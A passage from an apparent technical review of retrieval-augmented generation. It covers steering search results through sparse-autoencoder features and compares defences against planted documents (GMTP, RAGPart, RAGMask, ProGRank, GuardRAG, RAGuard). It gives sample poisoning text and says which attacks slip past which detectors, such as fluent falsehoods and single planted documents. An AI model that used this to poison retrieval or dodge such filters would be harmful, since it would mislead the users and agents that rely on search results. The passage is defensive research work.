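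Document edits raised MRR to 1.0, so a relevant document came first for every query. Query edits also improved the ranking until the change reached about twice the usual size of an activation, when scores fell. Kang and colleagues suggest that edits this strong may break the reconstructed embedding.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the edit moved only the relevant documents and moved them towards the query. If a system ranks by dot product, adding enough of any direction that points even slightly towards the query to a document's embedding will bring that document to the top, whether or not the direction represents a meaningful feature.

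Bouchacourt and Brison call this set-up "closed-loop" because the relevant documents served both to choose the edit and to score the gain. In their view, it shows that the sparse code contains information about relevance, but not that anyone could find the right feature without already knowing which documents were relevant. An operator who knew that could put those documents directly in the agent's input.

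### Queries with two sides

Kang and colleagues also chose features by their labels, which is closer to what an operator would do. For questions that can be answered from two perspectives, they amplified a feature for one perspective and counted how many of the top five documents matched it. For "What is the primary focus of a university education?", amplifying a feature for jobs and wages raised the count from 2 to 3, and amplifying one for learning and improvement raised it from 3 to 5.

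They did the same for four other questions, two of them with a different encoder, MiniCPM.

| Question about | Encoder | Feature amplified | Matching documents in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| University education | BGE | Employment, salary, wages | 2 → 3 |
| | | Growth, improvement, learning | 3 → 5 |
| Spread of infectious diseases | BGE | Health, nutrition, immune | 2 → 3 |
| | | Demographics, migration, populations | 1 → 4 |
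| Automotive emissions | BGE | Climate, weather, precipitation | 2 → 5 |
| | | Automotive, engineering, mechanics | 3 → 5 |
| Success of rehabilitation therapy | MiniCPM | Energy, transformation, healing | 0 → 0 |
| | | Time, duration, intervals | 0 → 5 |
| Choosing eyewear | MiniCPM | Health, vision, care | 1 → 5 |
| | | Glasses, eyewear, sunglasses | 2 → 4 |

Across the ten edits, the number of matching documents rose from 16 to 39 out of 50. One edit had no effect. These are case studies, so the average may not hold for other queries.

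The counts also don't measure whether the documents still answered the question. In two cases, the top result fit the amplified feature better than it fit the query. After the edit for time and duration, the top result for a query about what determines the success of rehabilitation said that recovery usually takes three to seven years. After the edit for vision care, the top result for a query about what shapes people's choice of eyewear was a post asking what time of day to have an eye exam.

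The size of the edit may explain this. For the university question, Kang and colleagues amplified the features by 0.5. If the query has length one and the feature direction is perpendicular to it, that turns the query by about 27 degrees, giving it a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original. When the similarity scores of the best documents differ by a few hundredths, a change that large can replace all of them.

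An operator who applied an edit to every query could also change unrelated searches. The feature labelled "health, nutrition, immune, disease, metabolism" is among the strongest features for queries about prisms in eyeglasses, the characteristics of the eucalyptus and how long children's coughs last. Turning it down to reduce medical results would also change searches about the eucalyptus.

### Feature edits against query rewriting

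An operator can also steer a search by rewording the query. O'Neill and colleagues compared rewording with changing features on 50 real literature searches in machine learning and 50 in astronomy. For each search, they set one of the query's active features to zero and raised another feature that the query didn't use. They picked both features at random from those with very accurate labels. A language model separately rewrote the query to drop the first feature's topic and emphasise the second's.

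Another language model then compared the top ten papers before and after the change and tried to pick which of five topics had gone up or down. Replacing the query altogether would easily raise the model's accuracy, so O'Neill and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the original and changed query embeddings. At a similarity of 0.75, accuracy was about 20% higher with feature edits than with query rewriting.

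This is useful evidence that an edit can have a recognisable effect on real search results. But the comparison probably favours feature edits somewhat, because a rewrite can move the embedding a long way merely by using different words, and the lower cosine counts against it even if the meaning hardly changes. Because the topics were chosen at random, nobody checked whether the new results were more useful to a researcher. A cosine of 0.75 is also a big change. An edit that added a single perpendicular vector would need one 0.88 times as long as the query embedding to produce it.

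O'Neill and colleagues also edited whole feature families, each made up of a general feature and more specific related ones. This was about as accurate as editing single features, but it beat rewriting only when the edit weakened the family. They suggest that removing a subject requires weakening all the related features, while promoting a general subject doesn't require every specific feature to be active.

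Their website, SAErch.ai, lets people make these edits with sliders. A user types a query, sees its strongest features, and moves a slider to strengthen or weaken each one. One example query is for measurable signatures of randomness in star formation. In its feature list, "Signature change in cosmology" ranks above "Star formation and related processes". Signature change is a concept from the theory of spacetime, so the feature probably responded to the word "signatures". A user who noticed this could correct it by turning the feature down, even without knowing the right answer.

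### Testing on new queries

Cai and colleagues met part of the closed-loop objection by choosing features on 30% of a dataset's queries and testing the edits on the remaining 70%. They scored each feature j by

$$\text{score}(j)=\big(\text{relevant pairs that share } j\big)-\big(\text{irrelevant pairs that share } j\big),$$

where a pair is a query and a document, and both must activate the feature. They called the highest-scoring features the key set. On four of the seven datasets this set had 256 features, and on the other three it had 1,024. They multiplied the key features' activations by a number between 0 and 2 in every query and document, decoded the results and ran the searches again. The baseline used decoded vectors with no edit, so reconstruction error doesn't explain the differences.

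Weakening the key features lowered NDCG@10 on most datasets, and strengthening them maintained or improved it. Strengthening an equally large set of other features lowered it. The features from Xetrieval, Cai and colleagues' method with feature elicitors, generally had larger effects in both directions than those from a plain SAE. The exception was Signal-1M, a collection of tweets. They think the tweets are too short and varied in subject to have a common set of useful features.

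This is better evidence than a perfect score on documents chosen in advance, because the edits helped with queries that weren't used to select them. But the edits changed hundreds of features across the whole index to tune a retriever for one kind of search. An overseer usually has a different use in mind, such as changing "infant health" alone to bring up the right passage about newborns, and this result doesn't show that would work. Choosing the key set also required relevance labels. The failure on Signal-1M suggests that a varied corpus may not have a suitable key set, and an agent's searches could be just as varied.

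### Ranking by the features themselves

The second method discards the dense score. The system computes a sparse code for every document and ranks documents by the features they share with the query, so the features no longer have to explain a separate ranking. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* calls its version Concept-Level Sparse Retrieval (CL-SR). It adapts BM25 by treating features as words and their activations as word counts:

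$$s(q,d)=\sum_{i}\text{IDF}(i)\;\frac{u_i\,(1+c)}{u_i+c}\;\cdot\;\frac{v_i\,(1+a)}{v_i+a\left(1-b+b\,\frac{\lVert v\rVert_1}{\text{average}}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the features that the query and the document share, where u_i is a feature's activation in the query and v_i is its activation in the document. As in ordinary BM25, the IDF factor gives more weight to rare features, a and c limit how much a very strong activation can add, and b lowers the scores of long documents. A document counts as long here if its total activation ‖v‖₁ is above average.

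Matching features can find passages that matching words misses. For a query about when a pregnant woman's "womb" rises above the pelvis, BM25 missed the passage with the answer, which uses the word "uterus" and compares its growth to blowing up a balloon. CL-SR retrieved the passage through features for the anatomy of the uterus and the stages of pregnancy. On the 988 MS MARCO queries for which BM25 did not rank the right passage in its top thousand, CL-SR had an MRR@10 of 0.143, compared with 0.185 for SimLM, the dense retriever it was built on.

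Across all MS MARCO test queries, CL-SR scored 0.368 with k = 128, compared with 0.411 for SimLM and 0.183 for BM25. Dense search with reconstructed embeddings had scored 0.371, so nearly all the loss seems to come from the SAE rather than from dropping the dense score. With k = 32, CL-SR scored 0.343 and the reconstructed embeddings 0.328. The IDF weights may have helped by reducing the influence of features active in almost every passage.

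Clavié and colleagues avoid some of this loss by working with token states. Their method, Latent Terms, runs each token's final state through an SAE with 32,768 features and keeps the 16 strongest. It then adds up each feature's activations over the whole text, takes the square root, and ranks with BM25. They trained the SAE on general web text, without queries or relevance labels. The table gives NDCG@10 for BEIR and recall@20 for LIMIT, the benchmark on which single-vector models do very badly.

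| Encoder | Test | Original retriever | Latent Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | BEIR | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | BEIR | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | BEIR | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| Contriever | LIMIT | 0.027 | 0.510 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | LIMIT | 0.857 | 0.832 |

Contriever's encoder is the same in both columns, so its LIMIT result shows that the token states contained the information needed to find many of the right profiles. Averaging them into one vector made that information unusable. GTE-ModernColBERT, which already compares token vectors directly, lost accuracy on both tests.

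Nomic's small gain on BEIR depends on tuning the BM25 settings to each dataset, as Clavié and colleagues did. With default settings, the average over 14 of the datasets was 0.527, compared with Nomic's own average of 0.530. The two methods therefore seem about equally good with this encoder.

The scoring formula also strongly affects retrieval quality. When Clavié and colleagues replaced BM25 with a plain dot product of the features, the average score on five datasets fell from 0.582 to 0.381. An auditor who explained a Latent Terms ranking by multiplying activations, without the BM25 weights, would therefore describe a different and much worse ranking.

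*Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Formal, Louis and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains the language model to retrieve through an SAE. Its system, SPLARE, adapts SPLADE, an earlier neural retriever that represents each text as a weighted list of words, including relevant words the text doesn't contain. SPLARE uses SAE features in place of words. It feeds the states from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B through an SAE that other researchers had trained, and keeps each feature's highest value across the tokens. Formal and colleagues then fine-tune the language model to imitate the scores of a cross-encoder, without changing the SAE.

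SPLARE did better in multilingual searches and on unfamiliar subjects than a version of SPLADE built on the same language model. Formal and colleagues report that it is the first sparse retriever of this kind to rival the best dense models on MMTEB, a large multilingual benchmark. A feature can represent a concept in many languages, while a vocabulary has separate words for it in different languages. Scores rose steadily as the SAE grew from about 16,000 features to a million.

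Formal and colleagues keep the SAE fixed partly so that its features stay interpretable. This preserves the features' directions, but fine-tuning changes the states that the SAE receives. A feature may therefore respond to different texts afterwards, so an auditor should retest its label. The lists of features are also long, since SPLARE keeps up to 40 per query and 400 per document in most of its tests.

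### Gains from the training data

A feature-based retriever can also outscore the original for reasons that have little to do with features. Bouchacourt and Brison used CURE's relevance labels in training, then compared their sparse codes with a control that had the same relevance training but no sparsity. The control had as many outputs as the embedding and kept them all active. These are the NDCG@10 scores, in per cent, with k = 256 for the sparse codes.

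| Dataset | BGE: original | Sparse | Control | Gemini: original | Sparse | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 53.1 | 60.5 | 60.2 | 52.8 | 59.9 | 61.4 |
| NFCorpus | 38.2 | 35.6 | 36.8 | 42.2 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| MIRIAD | 77.2 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 84.9 | 80.5 | 84.0 |
| R2MED Bioinformatics | 27.0 | 28.1 | 26.9 | 51.4 | 44.8 | 46.6 |
| R2MED Biology | 12.7 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 32.9 | 26.4 | 24.0 |
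| R2MED Medical Sciences | 27.8 | 29.1 | 28.6 | 52.5 | 47.9 | 38.4 |

On CURE, the sparse codes beat the original embeddings by about 7 points, but so did the control. When Bouchacourt and Brison trained the control without CURE's labels, it was no better than the original embeddings, so the gain comes mostly from training on those labels.

On the other five datasets, the sparse codes lost 4 to 7 points every time with Gemini embeddings. With BGE, they lost points on three datasets and gained slightly on two. Sparsity reduced the loss in some cases, most clearly on Medical Sciences with Gemini, where the control lost 14 points and the sparse codes lost fewer than 5. A hospital that trained such a system on one department's questions should expect better results there and test it carefully before using it in another.

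### A new retriever needs a new audit

Ranking by sparse codes makes the effects of edits much more predictable. If a document's score is the dot product of its sparse code and the query's, raising feature i in the query by δ adds exactly δv_i to the score, where v_i is the document's activation on that feature. Documents without the feature keep their scores, however much its direction overlaps with other features' directions.

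In Bouchacourt and Brison's failed retinoid search, for example, the correct passage scored about 0.08 lower than the one about acne patients. To close that gap, the operator would need to raise the query's activation on "infant health" from 0.4 to about 1.1. An edit that strong would also raise the score of any passage about infants, even one that didn't mention retinoids, so the correct passage still might not reach the top five.

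But all this explains and controls only the new retriever. If an agent reads documents chosen by the old one, the new retriever's features can't establish why the agent read them. Two retrievers can have the same average score and still return different documents. With Nomic, Latent Terms raised NDCG@10 from 0.813 to 0.885 on FEVER, a collection of claims to check, and lowered it from 0.412 to 0.350 on Climate-FEVER, a similar collection about the climate. These changes nearly cancel out in the average.

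An operator has to choose between auditing the existing system with an imperfect explanation and replacing it with a system whose scores are easier to explain. Replacement makes sense if the new retriever does well enough on the agent's own searches. An investigator will still need the old embeddings and index to explain past incidents. Replacement also immediately changes what the agent reads, so the operator should run both retrievers on logged queries and examine the documents that only one returns.

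### Access rules, filters and rerankers

Simpler tools than feature edits can also change what is retrieved. *Access rules* determine which documents a user or agent may read. *Metadata filters* restrict a search to documents with certain recorded properties, such as a date, department or source. Both can exclude a document regardless of its embedding. The next table compares them with the other options.

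| Tool | What it can do well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules | Keep forbidden documents out of every search | Depend on correct permissions |
| Metadata filters | Enforce exact limits, such as "published since 2024" | Can't use a property that nobody recorded |
| Query rewriting | Change the request in words a person can read | Has uncertain effects on the embedding |
| Reranking | Judge each document together with the query | Can't recover a document missing from the shortlist |
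| Editing features in a dense index | Adjust the weight of a subject by degrees | Also moves documents with overlapping directions |
| Ranking by sparse codes | Show and change each feature's contribution | Requires a new retriever |

Access rules are the right tool for confidential files. If a company weakens a feature for wages to keep salary records from an agent, the records may still appear in the top five results. A permission check gives the same result however the agent words its query, and an administrator can test it without knowing anything about embeddings.

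Query rewriting works even with search services that don't reveal their embeddings, where feature edits are impossible. It is also easier to review, because a person can read the new query. Its main drawback is that a small change in wording can have unintended effects. For example, adding "other than triptans" to a search for migraine treatments can bring up documents about triptans.

An edit with a negative δ, which subtracts the triptan direction, could do better on that query. But it would lower the scores of all documents that extend along that direction, including reviews that compare triptans with the alternatives, which may be the best sources available. A reranker is more likely to distinguish a useful comparison from a page that only recommends triptans.

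Of the steering experiments above, only the one by O'Neill and colleagues compared steering with an ordinary tool. A proper test would give each method the same goal and information, then compare how many wanted and unwanted documents each puts in the top five and how much each affects unrelated searches. Until someone runs this test, feature edits are easiest to justify for preferences that are matters of degree and aren't recorded in metadata, such as giving somewhat more weight to practical advice than to theory.

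### Does blocking a feature block a topic?

Blocking a topic is harder than promoting one, because the operator has to deal with every route by which a document on the topic can reach the agent. Promoting a topic takes only one feature that brings up some good documents.

Several features usually represent a topic, and their directions overlap. Suppose a query activates "kidney stones" at 0.5 and "kidney disease" at 0.3, and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Together the two features contribute 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.68 along the "kidney stones" direction. Setting "kidney stones" to zero leaves 0.18, about a quarter of the original amount, so the query still points partly towards documents about kidney stones.

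The operator could instead remove everything that lies along that direction, as Cai and colleagues did when they erased features to test explanations. This would remove the 0.18, but it would also remove part of "kidney disease", reducing its length from 0.3 to 0.24. The rest would still match documents about kidney stones that also activate "kidney disease". Removing that feature as well would harm searches for other kidney conditions.

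Preserving the reconstruction error can also let through content the operator wants to block, because the error contains whatever the SAE couldn't represent, which may include the name of a drug or a rare disease. Discarding the error prevents this but makes every edited search less accurate, so an edit that works well for steering may not work well for blocking.

Another option is to exclude every document in which the feature is active. This works like a metadata filter whose tags come from the SAE, so it repeats the SAE's mistakes. A filter on the "laboratory" feature would have missed the passage with the retinoid testing schedule, and one on "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions" would exclude pages about divorce lawyers. Ranking by sparse codes removes the leaks caused by overlapping directions and reconstruction error, but it still has trouble with documents that lack the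 expected feature.

Even a successful edit to the query only lowers the scores of documents on the blocked topic. A retriever normally returns n documents however low their scores are, so these documents can still fill the list if nothing else in the corpus fits the query. A minimum score would help, but the operator would have to set it separately for each retriever, and some useful searches would return nothing.

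Agents also search many times. If a block keeps a topic out of the top five results in 90% of searches, and the searches are independent, then the chance that an agent sees at least one document on the topic over 20 searches is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Searches within a task are not independent, but an agent that fails to find something tends to try different words, which is likely to expose gaps in the block.

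An operator who still wants to block a topic through features should measure the leaks directly. People should first mark the documents on the topic without using the SAE. The operator can then search with many wordings, including synonyms, names of specific examples and indirect descriptions, and count how often a marked document reaches the agent before and after the block. Running the agent's ordinary queries as well would show how many unrelated results the block changes. If even one leak would be unacceptable, the operator should block the marked documents with an access rule, and the features are more useful for finding documents on the topic that people failed to mark.

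## Detecting planted documents before the agent reads them

Planted documents and good answers both have to be close to the query. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) therefore warn in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* that a classifier that uses only embeddings may reject relevant documents and let planted ones through. Filtering out the results most similar to the query would mostly remove the best ones.

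Most detectors look for side effects of the attack, such as odd wording or several documents that repeat the same claim. They will usually miss a planted document that has no such side effects.

### Vector length and perplexity

The check that needs the least computation is measuring the length of each document's embedding. In systems that rank by dot product, successful planted documents tend to have unusually long vectors, so a filter can reject any document whose vector exceeds a set length. This doesn't work if every vector has length one. Kim and colleagues found that the filter removed at least 95% of the planted documents retrieved by Contriever, but at most 13% of those retrieved by Dense Passage Retrieval.

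Another common check is *perplexity*, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) changed irrelevant documents from Natural Questions in several ways to get them retrieved. Before the changes, the documents had a perplexity of 143, which means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 143 equally likely ones.

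| Change to the document | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Tokens fitted to the ANCE encoder | 5,726 |
| Tokens fitted to Contriever | 989 |
| Tokens fitted to GTE | 224 |
| Tokens fitted to Multilingual E5 | 113 |
| The query itself added | 119 |
| Rewritten by a language model trained for the attack | 74 |

A perplexity filter would easily catch the first two, but the last three look more ordinary than the original documents. The figures for GTE and E5 may be low partly because the attack ran for only 30 steps, which was often too few to succeed against those encoders.

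### Testing the words that matter most

GMTP, short for Gradient-based Masked Token Probability, checks only the words that contribute most to the match. It has four steps:

1. For each token t in the document, calculate how sensitive the similarity score is to that token's input vector e_t:
$$g_t=\left\lVert\nabla_{e_t}\,\text{sim}(q,d)\right\rVert$$
2. Select up to ten tokens with the highest values, ignoring any that are below average.
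3. Hide each selected token in turn and have BERT estimate the probability of the original token in the gap.
4. Average the five lowest probabilities, and remove the document if the average is below a cut-off.

One planted text in these experiments began "dade approved sweaters none cheerleading champaign" and continued with a sentence about school uniforms. The opening words raise the similarity score, but BERT assigns them very low probability.

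Kim and colleagues set the cut-off at a tenth of the average score for 1,000 queries and their relevant documents. With Dense Passage Retrieval on Natural Questions, that average was 0.225, so the cut-off was about 0.02. Documents planted by the PoisonedRAG attack averaged 0.0002. GMTP removed at least 96.7% of the retrieved planted documents in every combination of three attacks, three datasets and two retrievers. A perplexity filter caught between 2% and 87% of the documents planted by one of these attacks, which used a language model to make its text sound natural.

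The method also removed up to about 5% of legitimate documents. Even without an attack, it lowered Contriever's NDCG@10 from 0.515 to 0.386 on MS MARCO and from 0.604 to 0.519 on HotpotQA. Kim and colleagues note that relevant documents can contain rare but important tokens that are hard to predict. An unusual name, for example, may be the main reason a document matches the query. The method may therefore disproportionately remove the documents an agent most needs.

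GMTP is also less effective when planted documents contain less odd wording. It caught 50% to 70% of the retrieved PoisonedRAG documents when the attack fitted only one token in each. Kim and colleagues did not test false documents with no fitted tokens, but they expect GMTP to have difficulty detecting them.

### Splitting and masking documents

Pathmanathan and colleagues' two defences are meant to weaken the attacker's words even if those words look natural. One of them, *RAGPart*, splits every document into fragments and embeds each one separately. It then averages the embeddings of different combinations of fragments, builds an index for each combination, searches all the indexes, and returns the documents that appear most often. This relies on the fact that encoders tend to give a fragment an embedding similar to the whole document's.

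Suppose a document has five fragments, two of which contain the attacker's words, and RAGPart combines three at a time. Of the ten possible combinations, nine contain at least one of the attacker's fragments, but only three contain both. If one of these fragments is not enough to get a combination's averaged embedding retrieved, the document appears in only three of the ten searches, and genuine documents that appear in more searches can displace it. If three fragments contain the attacker's words, seven combinations include at least two of them, and the defence is likely to fail.

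RAGPart does most of its work before any query arrives, but in this example it has to store and search ten vectors per document.

*RAGMask* works on the results of a single search. It retrieves more documents than the agent needs, hides one short piece of a document at a time, and recalculates the document's similarity score. If hiding a piece lowers the score by more than a set amount, RAGMask deletes that piece. It then reranks the edited documents. With 20 documents of 500 tokens and pieces of 10 tokens, this takes 1,000 extra runs of the encoder per query. RAGMask may also delete the key sentence of a genuine document, because that sentence may account for much of the document's score.

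In tests with four retrievers and two datasets, RAGPart and RAGMask both reduced the number of successful retrieval attacks. RAGPart was slightly more effective, but RAGMask kept more of the genuine results. Both also worked when the attacker added the query to the document, an attack that perplexity and paraphrasing defenses did not stop.

In all these attacks, the original document was irrelevant and needed extra words to be retrieved. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that their defences can't stop a document saying that the capital of France is Berlin. That document is already relevant to a question about the capital of France, so it has no suspicious words to remove. They argue that nothing at the retrieval stage can identify such a document, because retrievers learn which texts are about the same thing, not which are true.

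### Checking whether the match is stable

Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026), in *ProGRank*, start from the idea that an optimised document often owes its high score to a few fragile features of the text. Their method scores each query and document 20 times, each time randomly dropping some of the document's tokens and switching off parts of the encoder. In each run r, it calculates a gradient g_r, which shows how the score would respond to small changes in one layer's parameters. It then measures how well the R = 20 gradients agree:

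$$\text{agreement}=\frac{\left\lVert\frac{1}{R}\sum_r g_r\right\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_r\lVert g_r\rVert^2}}$$

The result is 1 if all the gradients are identical. Two gradients of equal length give 0.71 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they point in opposite directions. ProGRank lowers a document's score if agreement is low, and lowers it further if some of the runs differ greatly from the average. It doesn't remove any documents or need another language model.

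Yin and colleagues multiply the penalties by a weight between 0 and 1, intended to make them apply mainly to documents with high similarity scores. But the weight hardly varies when the scores are cosines. A document scoring 0.3 below the centre of the weighting still receives 43% of its penalty, and one scoring 0.1 above it receives 52%. The second penalty can also approach 6 before weighting, while a cosine can't exceed 1. Stability may therefore affect the final order more than relevance does, which could lower the rank of genuine documents whose scores are unstable.

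### Groups of similar documents

An attacker who plants several documents to support one false answer may make them so similar that they can be detected. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern. It retrieves ten documents instead of five, removes near-duplicates, and measures the distance from each document to its nearest neighbour. It then sorts these distances, finds the largest gap between consecutive values, and uses the middle of that gap as the threshold for clustering the documents. If the threshold is above 0.702, it leaves the documents ungrouped.

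Each cluster C of at least three documents then gets a score:

$$\text{suspicion}(C)=\cos(q,\mu)\cdot\frac{\log(|C|+1)}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the cluster's centre, |C| is the number of documents in it, and σ is their average distance from the centre. The system removes the cluster with the highest score.

In one example, five planted passages claimed that the footballer Peter Schmeichel was voted the world's best defender in 1992, when he was actually voted the best goalkeeper. These passages had nearest-neighbour distances between 0.32 and 0.36, and the next smallest distance was 0.61. The threshold was therefore 0.49, which put the planted passages in a cluster of their own.

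Across three attacks and three datasets, planted documents clustered more tightly than genuine ones. Depending on the attack and dataset, the average distance between planted documents was 0.22 to 0.52, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 between genuine documents. Planted documents were also closer on average to each other than to genuine ones in 896 of 900 cases, but this is less useful for telling the two groups apart, because genuine documents were usually closer to each other than to planted ones too.

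With five planted documents per question, GuardRAG reduced the share of GPT-4o's responses that contained the false answer from 30% to 8% on HotpotQA, from 40% to 0% on Natural Questions, and from 23% to 2% on MS MARCO. It took 7.7 seconds per query, including the time to generate the answer.

Clustering should fail to detect a single planted document, because there are no other planted documents to group it with. GuardRAG ignores clusters of fewer than three, so one or two planted documents escape unless they end up in a cluster with genuine ones. The defence could even help the attacker, because if four genuine passages agree and one planted passage contradicts them, the genuine ones may form the only cluster large enough to remove. Jiao and colleagues found a related problem when they filled clean search results with different wordings of correct passages. The system removed 36% of the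 genuine documents, and the generator's accuracy was 72%, compared with 90% on ordinary clean results.

A single document is a realistic attack, and the GeminiJack flaw required no more than that.

### Two systems called RAGuard

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter called RAGuard that examines each retrieved text separately. It retrieves 15 texts instead of 5, splits each in half, and calculates the perplexity of each half. It rejects a text if the difference between the two values, or the higher of them, is extreme compared with 1,000 random texts from the corpus. This can catch a document with gibberish in one half and a fluent falsehood in the other. The filter also rejects texts unusually similar to the query.

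Against PoisonedRAG, the detector missed 4% to 8% of planted texts and wrongly rejected 3% to 10% of genuine ones on the three main datasets. A filter that measured the perplexity of whole texts missed 41% to 59% of planted texts. This conflicts with the result from Kim and colleagues, whose whole-text perplexity filter caught over 99% of PoisonedRAG documents. The two studies set their thresholds differently and may have produced different planted texts.

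Cheng and colleagues describe the similarity rule's threshold as the 97.5th percentile of similarity for random texts in the corpus. But the top 15 results from millions of texts would almost always exceed that level, so the rule as described would reject nearly everything. The low error rates suggest that the experiments used a different comparison. An auditor should set the threshold using genuine search results.

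In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) describe an unrelated system with two layers. The first trains the retriever to rank false rewrites of a passage below the original. This is a direct attempt to solve the "capital of France" problem, but the results were mixed. An attack counted as successful only if the poisoned passage ranked high and misled the generator. When 10% of the examples were poisoned, training lowered the attack success rate from 10.1% to 7.2%, but when 5% were poisoned, the rate rose from 6.1% to 9.1%.

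The second layer generates an answer with all the documents, then again with each document left out in turn, and removes the one whose absence changes the answer most or makes the model more certain. For five documents, this takes six runs of the generator before the final answer. No attack succeeded in tests of this layer, but Kumar and colleagues used simple rewrites and did not test PoisonedRAG. Unlike clustering, which can miss a planted document that stands alone, this layer misses planted documents that support each other. Kumar and colleagues explain that removing one leaves the others to support the false answer.

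### Results and costs compared

Yin and colleagues tested several defences under the same conditions, including GRADA, a graph-based reranker, and an earlier version of Kumar and colleagues' RAGuard. The table shows the share of answers that a language model judged to support the attacker's claim, averaged over three attacks.

| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | Seconds per query |
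|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 75.6% | 89.1% | – |
| Kumar and colleagues' RAGuard, earlier version | 37.7% | 30.7% | 38.5% | 118.2 |
| GRADA | 8.1% | 5.5% | 2.7% | 0.9 |
| GMTP | 2.1% | 9.3% | 6.9% | 14.6 |
| ProGRank | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.7 |

ProGRank's zeros come from searches of small pools, each with 50 genuine passages and the documents planted for that query. A full index could contain many more genuine documents with unstable scores. The defenses also made answers less accurate when there was no attack. On HotpotQA, the overlap between the generated and correct answers fell from 0.44 to 0.30 with ProGRank and GMTP, and to 0.25 with GRADA. It fell only to 0.43 with RAGuard, which stopped the fewest attacks.

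Attackers who know how a detector works can usually design documents that weaken it.

### What sparse features could show

No published experiment seems to have used SAE features of retriever embeddings to detect planted documents, so the case for them is still theoretical. One possible advantage is that an SAE can process every document when it enters the index, while GMTP, ProGRank and clustering need a query. An auditor could then examine suspicious documents before any agent searches for them.

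An unusual combination of features might indicate a planted document. A document fitted to many unrelated queries could activate features for kidney stones, divorce lawyers and phone prices, which few genuine pages combine. The auditor could count how often each pair of features occurs together in the corpus and flag documents with many rare pairs.

Detecting planted documents by their rare feature pairs would need a large corpus. An SAE with 24,576 features has about 302 million possible pairs, and a document with 64 active features contains 2,016 of them. In a corpus of 8.8 million documents, each pair would occur 59 times on average, so a rare pair might be a sign that a document was planted. In a corpus of 100,000 documents, the average is 0.67, and most genuine documents would probably contain some pairs that occur nowhere else. A company with a small archive would have to group related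 features or collect the counts from other text.

Some planted documents might instead have unusually weak features. If an encoder's embeddings all have length one and an average pairwise cosine of 0.64, the average embedding has length 0.8, and a typical document lies 0.6 from it. A planted document that points exactly along the common direction lies only 0.2 from it. An SAE typically starts by subtracting an offset near the average, so it would have little left to represent for that document. But measuring the distance from the average directly would flag the same document without an SAE.

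High reconstruction error is another possible signal, because an SAE trained on genuine text may not have the directions needed to rebuild the embedding of gibberish. However, a planted document's embedding must be close to the target query's for the document to be retrieved, which limits how unusual the embedding can be. If the two have a cosine of 0.9 and the SAE reconstructs the query well, most of the document's embedding lies along a direction the SAE can rebuild. Genuine tables, source code and documents about rare names may also have higher errors, so the auditor should compare a document's error with that of similar documents.

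Features could also help an auditor investigate an alarm from another detector. If GMTP flags a page because of a few improbable words, the auditor can embed the page with and without them and see which features change. If removing a string of nonsense also removes a strong feature for "buying a phone", that would be good evidence of manipulation. If the words are an unusual surname and the only features that change concern that person's field, the alarm is more likely to be false. Changes in labeled features are easier to understand than a change in a similarity score.

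### Falsehoods that features would miss

SAE features are little help in detecting a planted passage that is fluent and relevant but false. One of Jiao and colleagues' test questions asks which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania. Five planted passages say Montgomery County, and four genuine ones support the correct answer, Lehigh County. GuardRAG put all nine in one cluster and removed them. An SAE would probably find features for Pennsylvania, small towns and counties in both the planted and genuine passages. Even if it had a separate feature for each county, someone reading the features could tell that the passages disagree but not which are right.

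This gap is serious because such falsehoods are easy to write, and Zou and colleagues' untuned texts showed that they often work. To catch one, an auditor has to check the claim against a trusted source or find out where the document came from.

If the index already contains many planted documents when the auditor trains the SAE, the SAE may learn features for their wording and reconstruct them accurately. A handful of planted documents among millions would have little effect, but thousands might start to look normal. Where possible, the auditor should train on a copy of the corpus from before the suspected attack.

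### Are simpler classifiers better?

Even if sparse features help detect planted documents, the original embedding may help more. The natural baseline is a *linear probe* on that embedding, a classifier that multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results.

Research on the internal activations of language models mostly favours ordinary probes over those based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary methods when examples were few, one class was rare, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. The SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. An auditor faces similar conditions, since planted documents are rare and the next attack may differ from the last.

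Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in 2025 for probes trained to recognise harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes on the raw activations worked almost perfectly, even on new kinds of requests, where probes on SAE features did noticeably worse.

Both teams studied activations inside a language model, so their results don't settle the question for retrieval. But linear probes may do well on embeddings too. In the example of a planted document that points exactly along the common direction, its embedding has a component of 1 along that direction, compared with about 0.8 for typical documents. A linear probe could use that difference to separate them.

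Defenders of SAEs reply that SAEs are mainly useful for finding concepts nobody knew to look for. A probe needs examples of planted documents, whereas an SAE can list whatever concepts the corpus contains. An auditor could compare the features of documents added this month with those of older documents and investigate any feature that has suddenly become common. That might reveal a campaign to promote a fictitious company before anyone had labelled an example.

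Newer evidence weakens this reply as well. Researchers gave a language-model agent a searchable database of activations and the texts that produced them, and tools to average activations and remove directions from them. The agent formed hypotheses from the texts it found and tested them by building linear probes. This method needed no training and did better than SAE-based agents at both detecting known concepts and discovering new ones. It could suit retrieval particularly well, because a retriever's index is already a searchable database of vectors linked to texts.

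### An experiment that would decide it

A fair test would use at least two retrievers, one that is easy to attack, such as Contriever, and one that resists most attacks, such as Qwen3. Researchers would train an SAE for each on a clean corpus and then plant four kinds of documents:

- gibberish fitted to a broad set of queries;
- a false answer with extra tokens fitted to one question;
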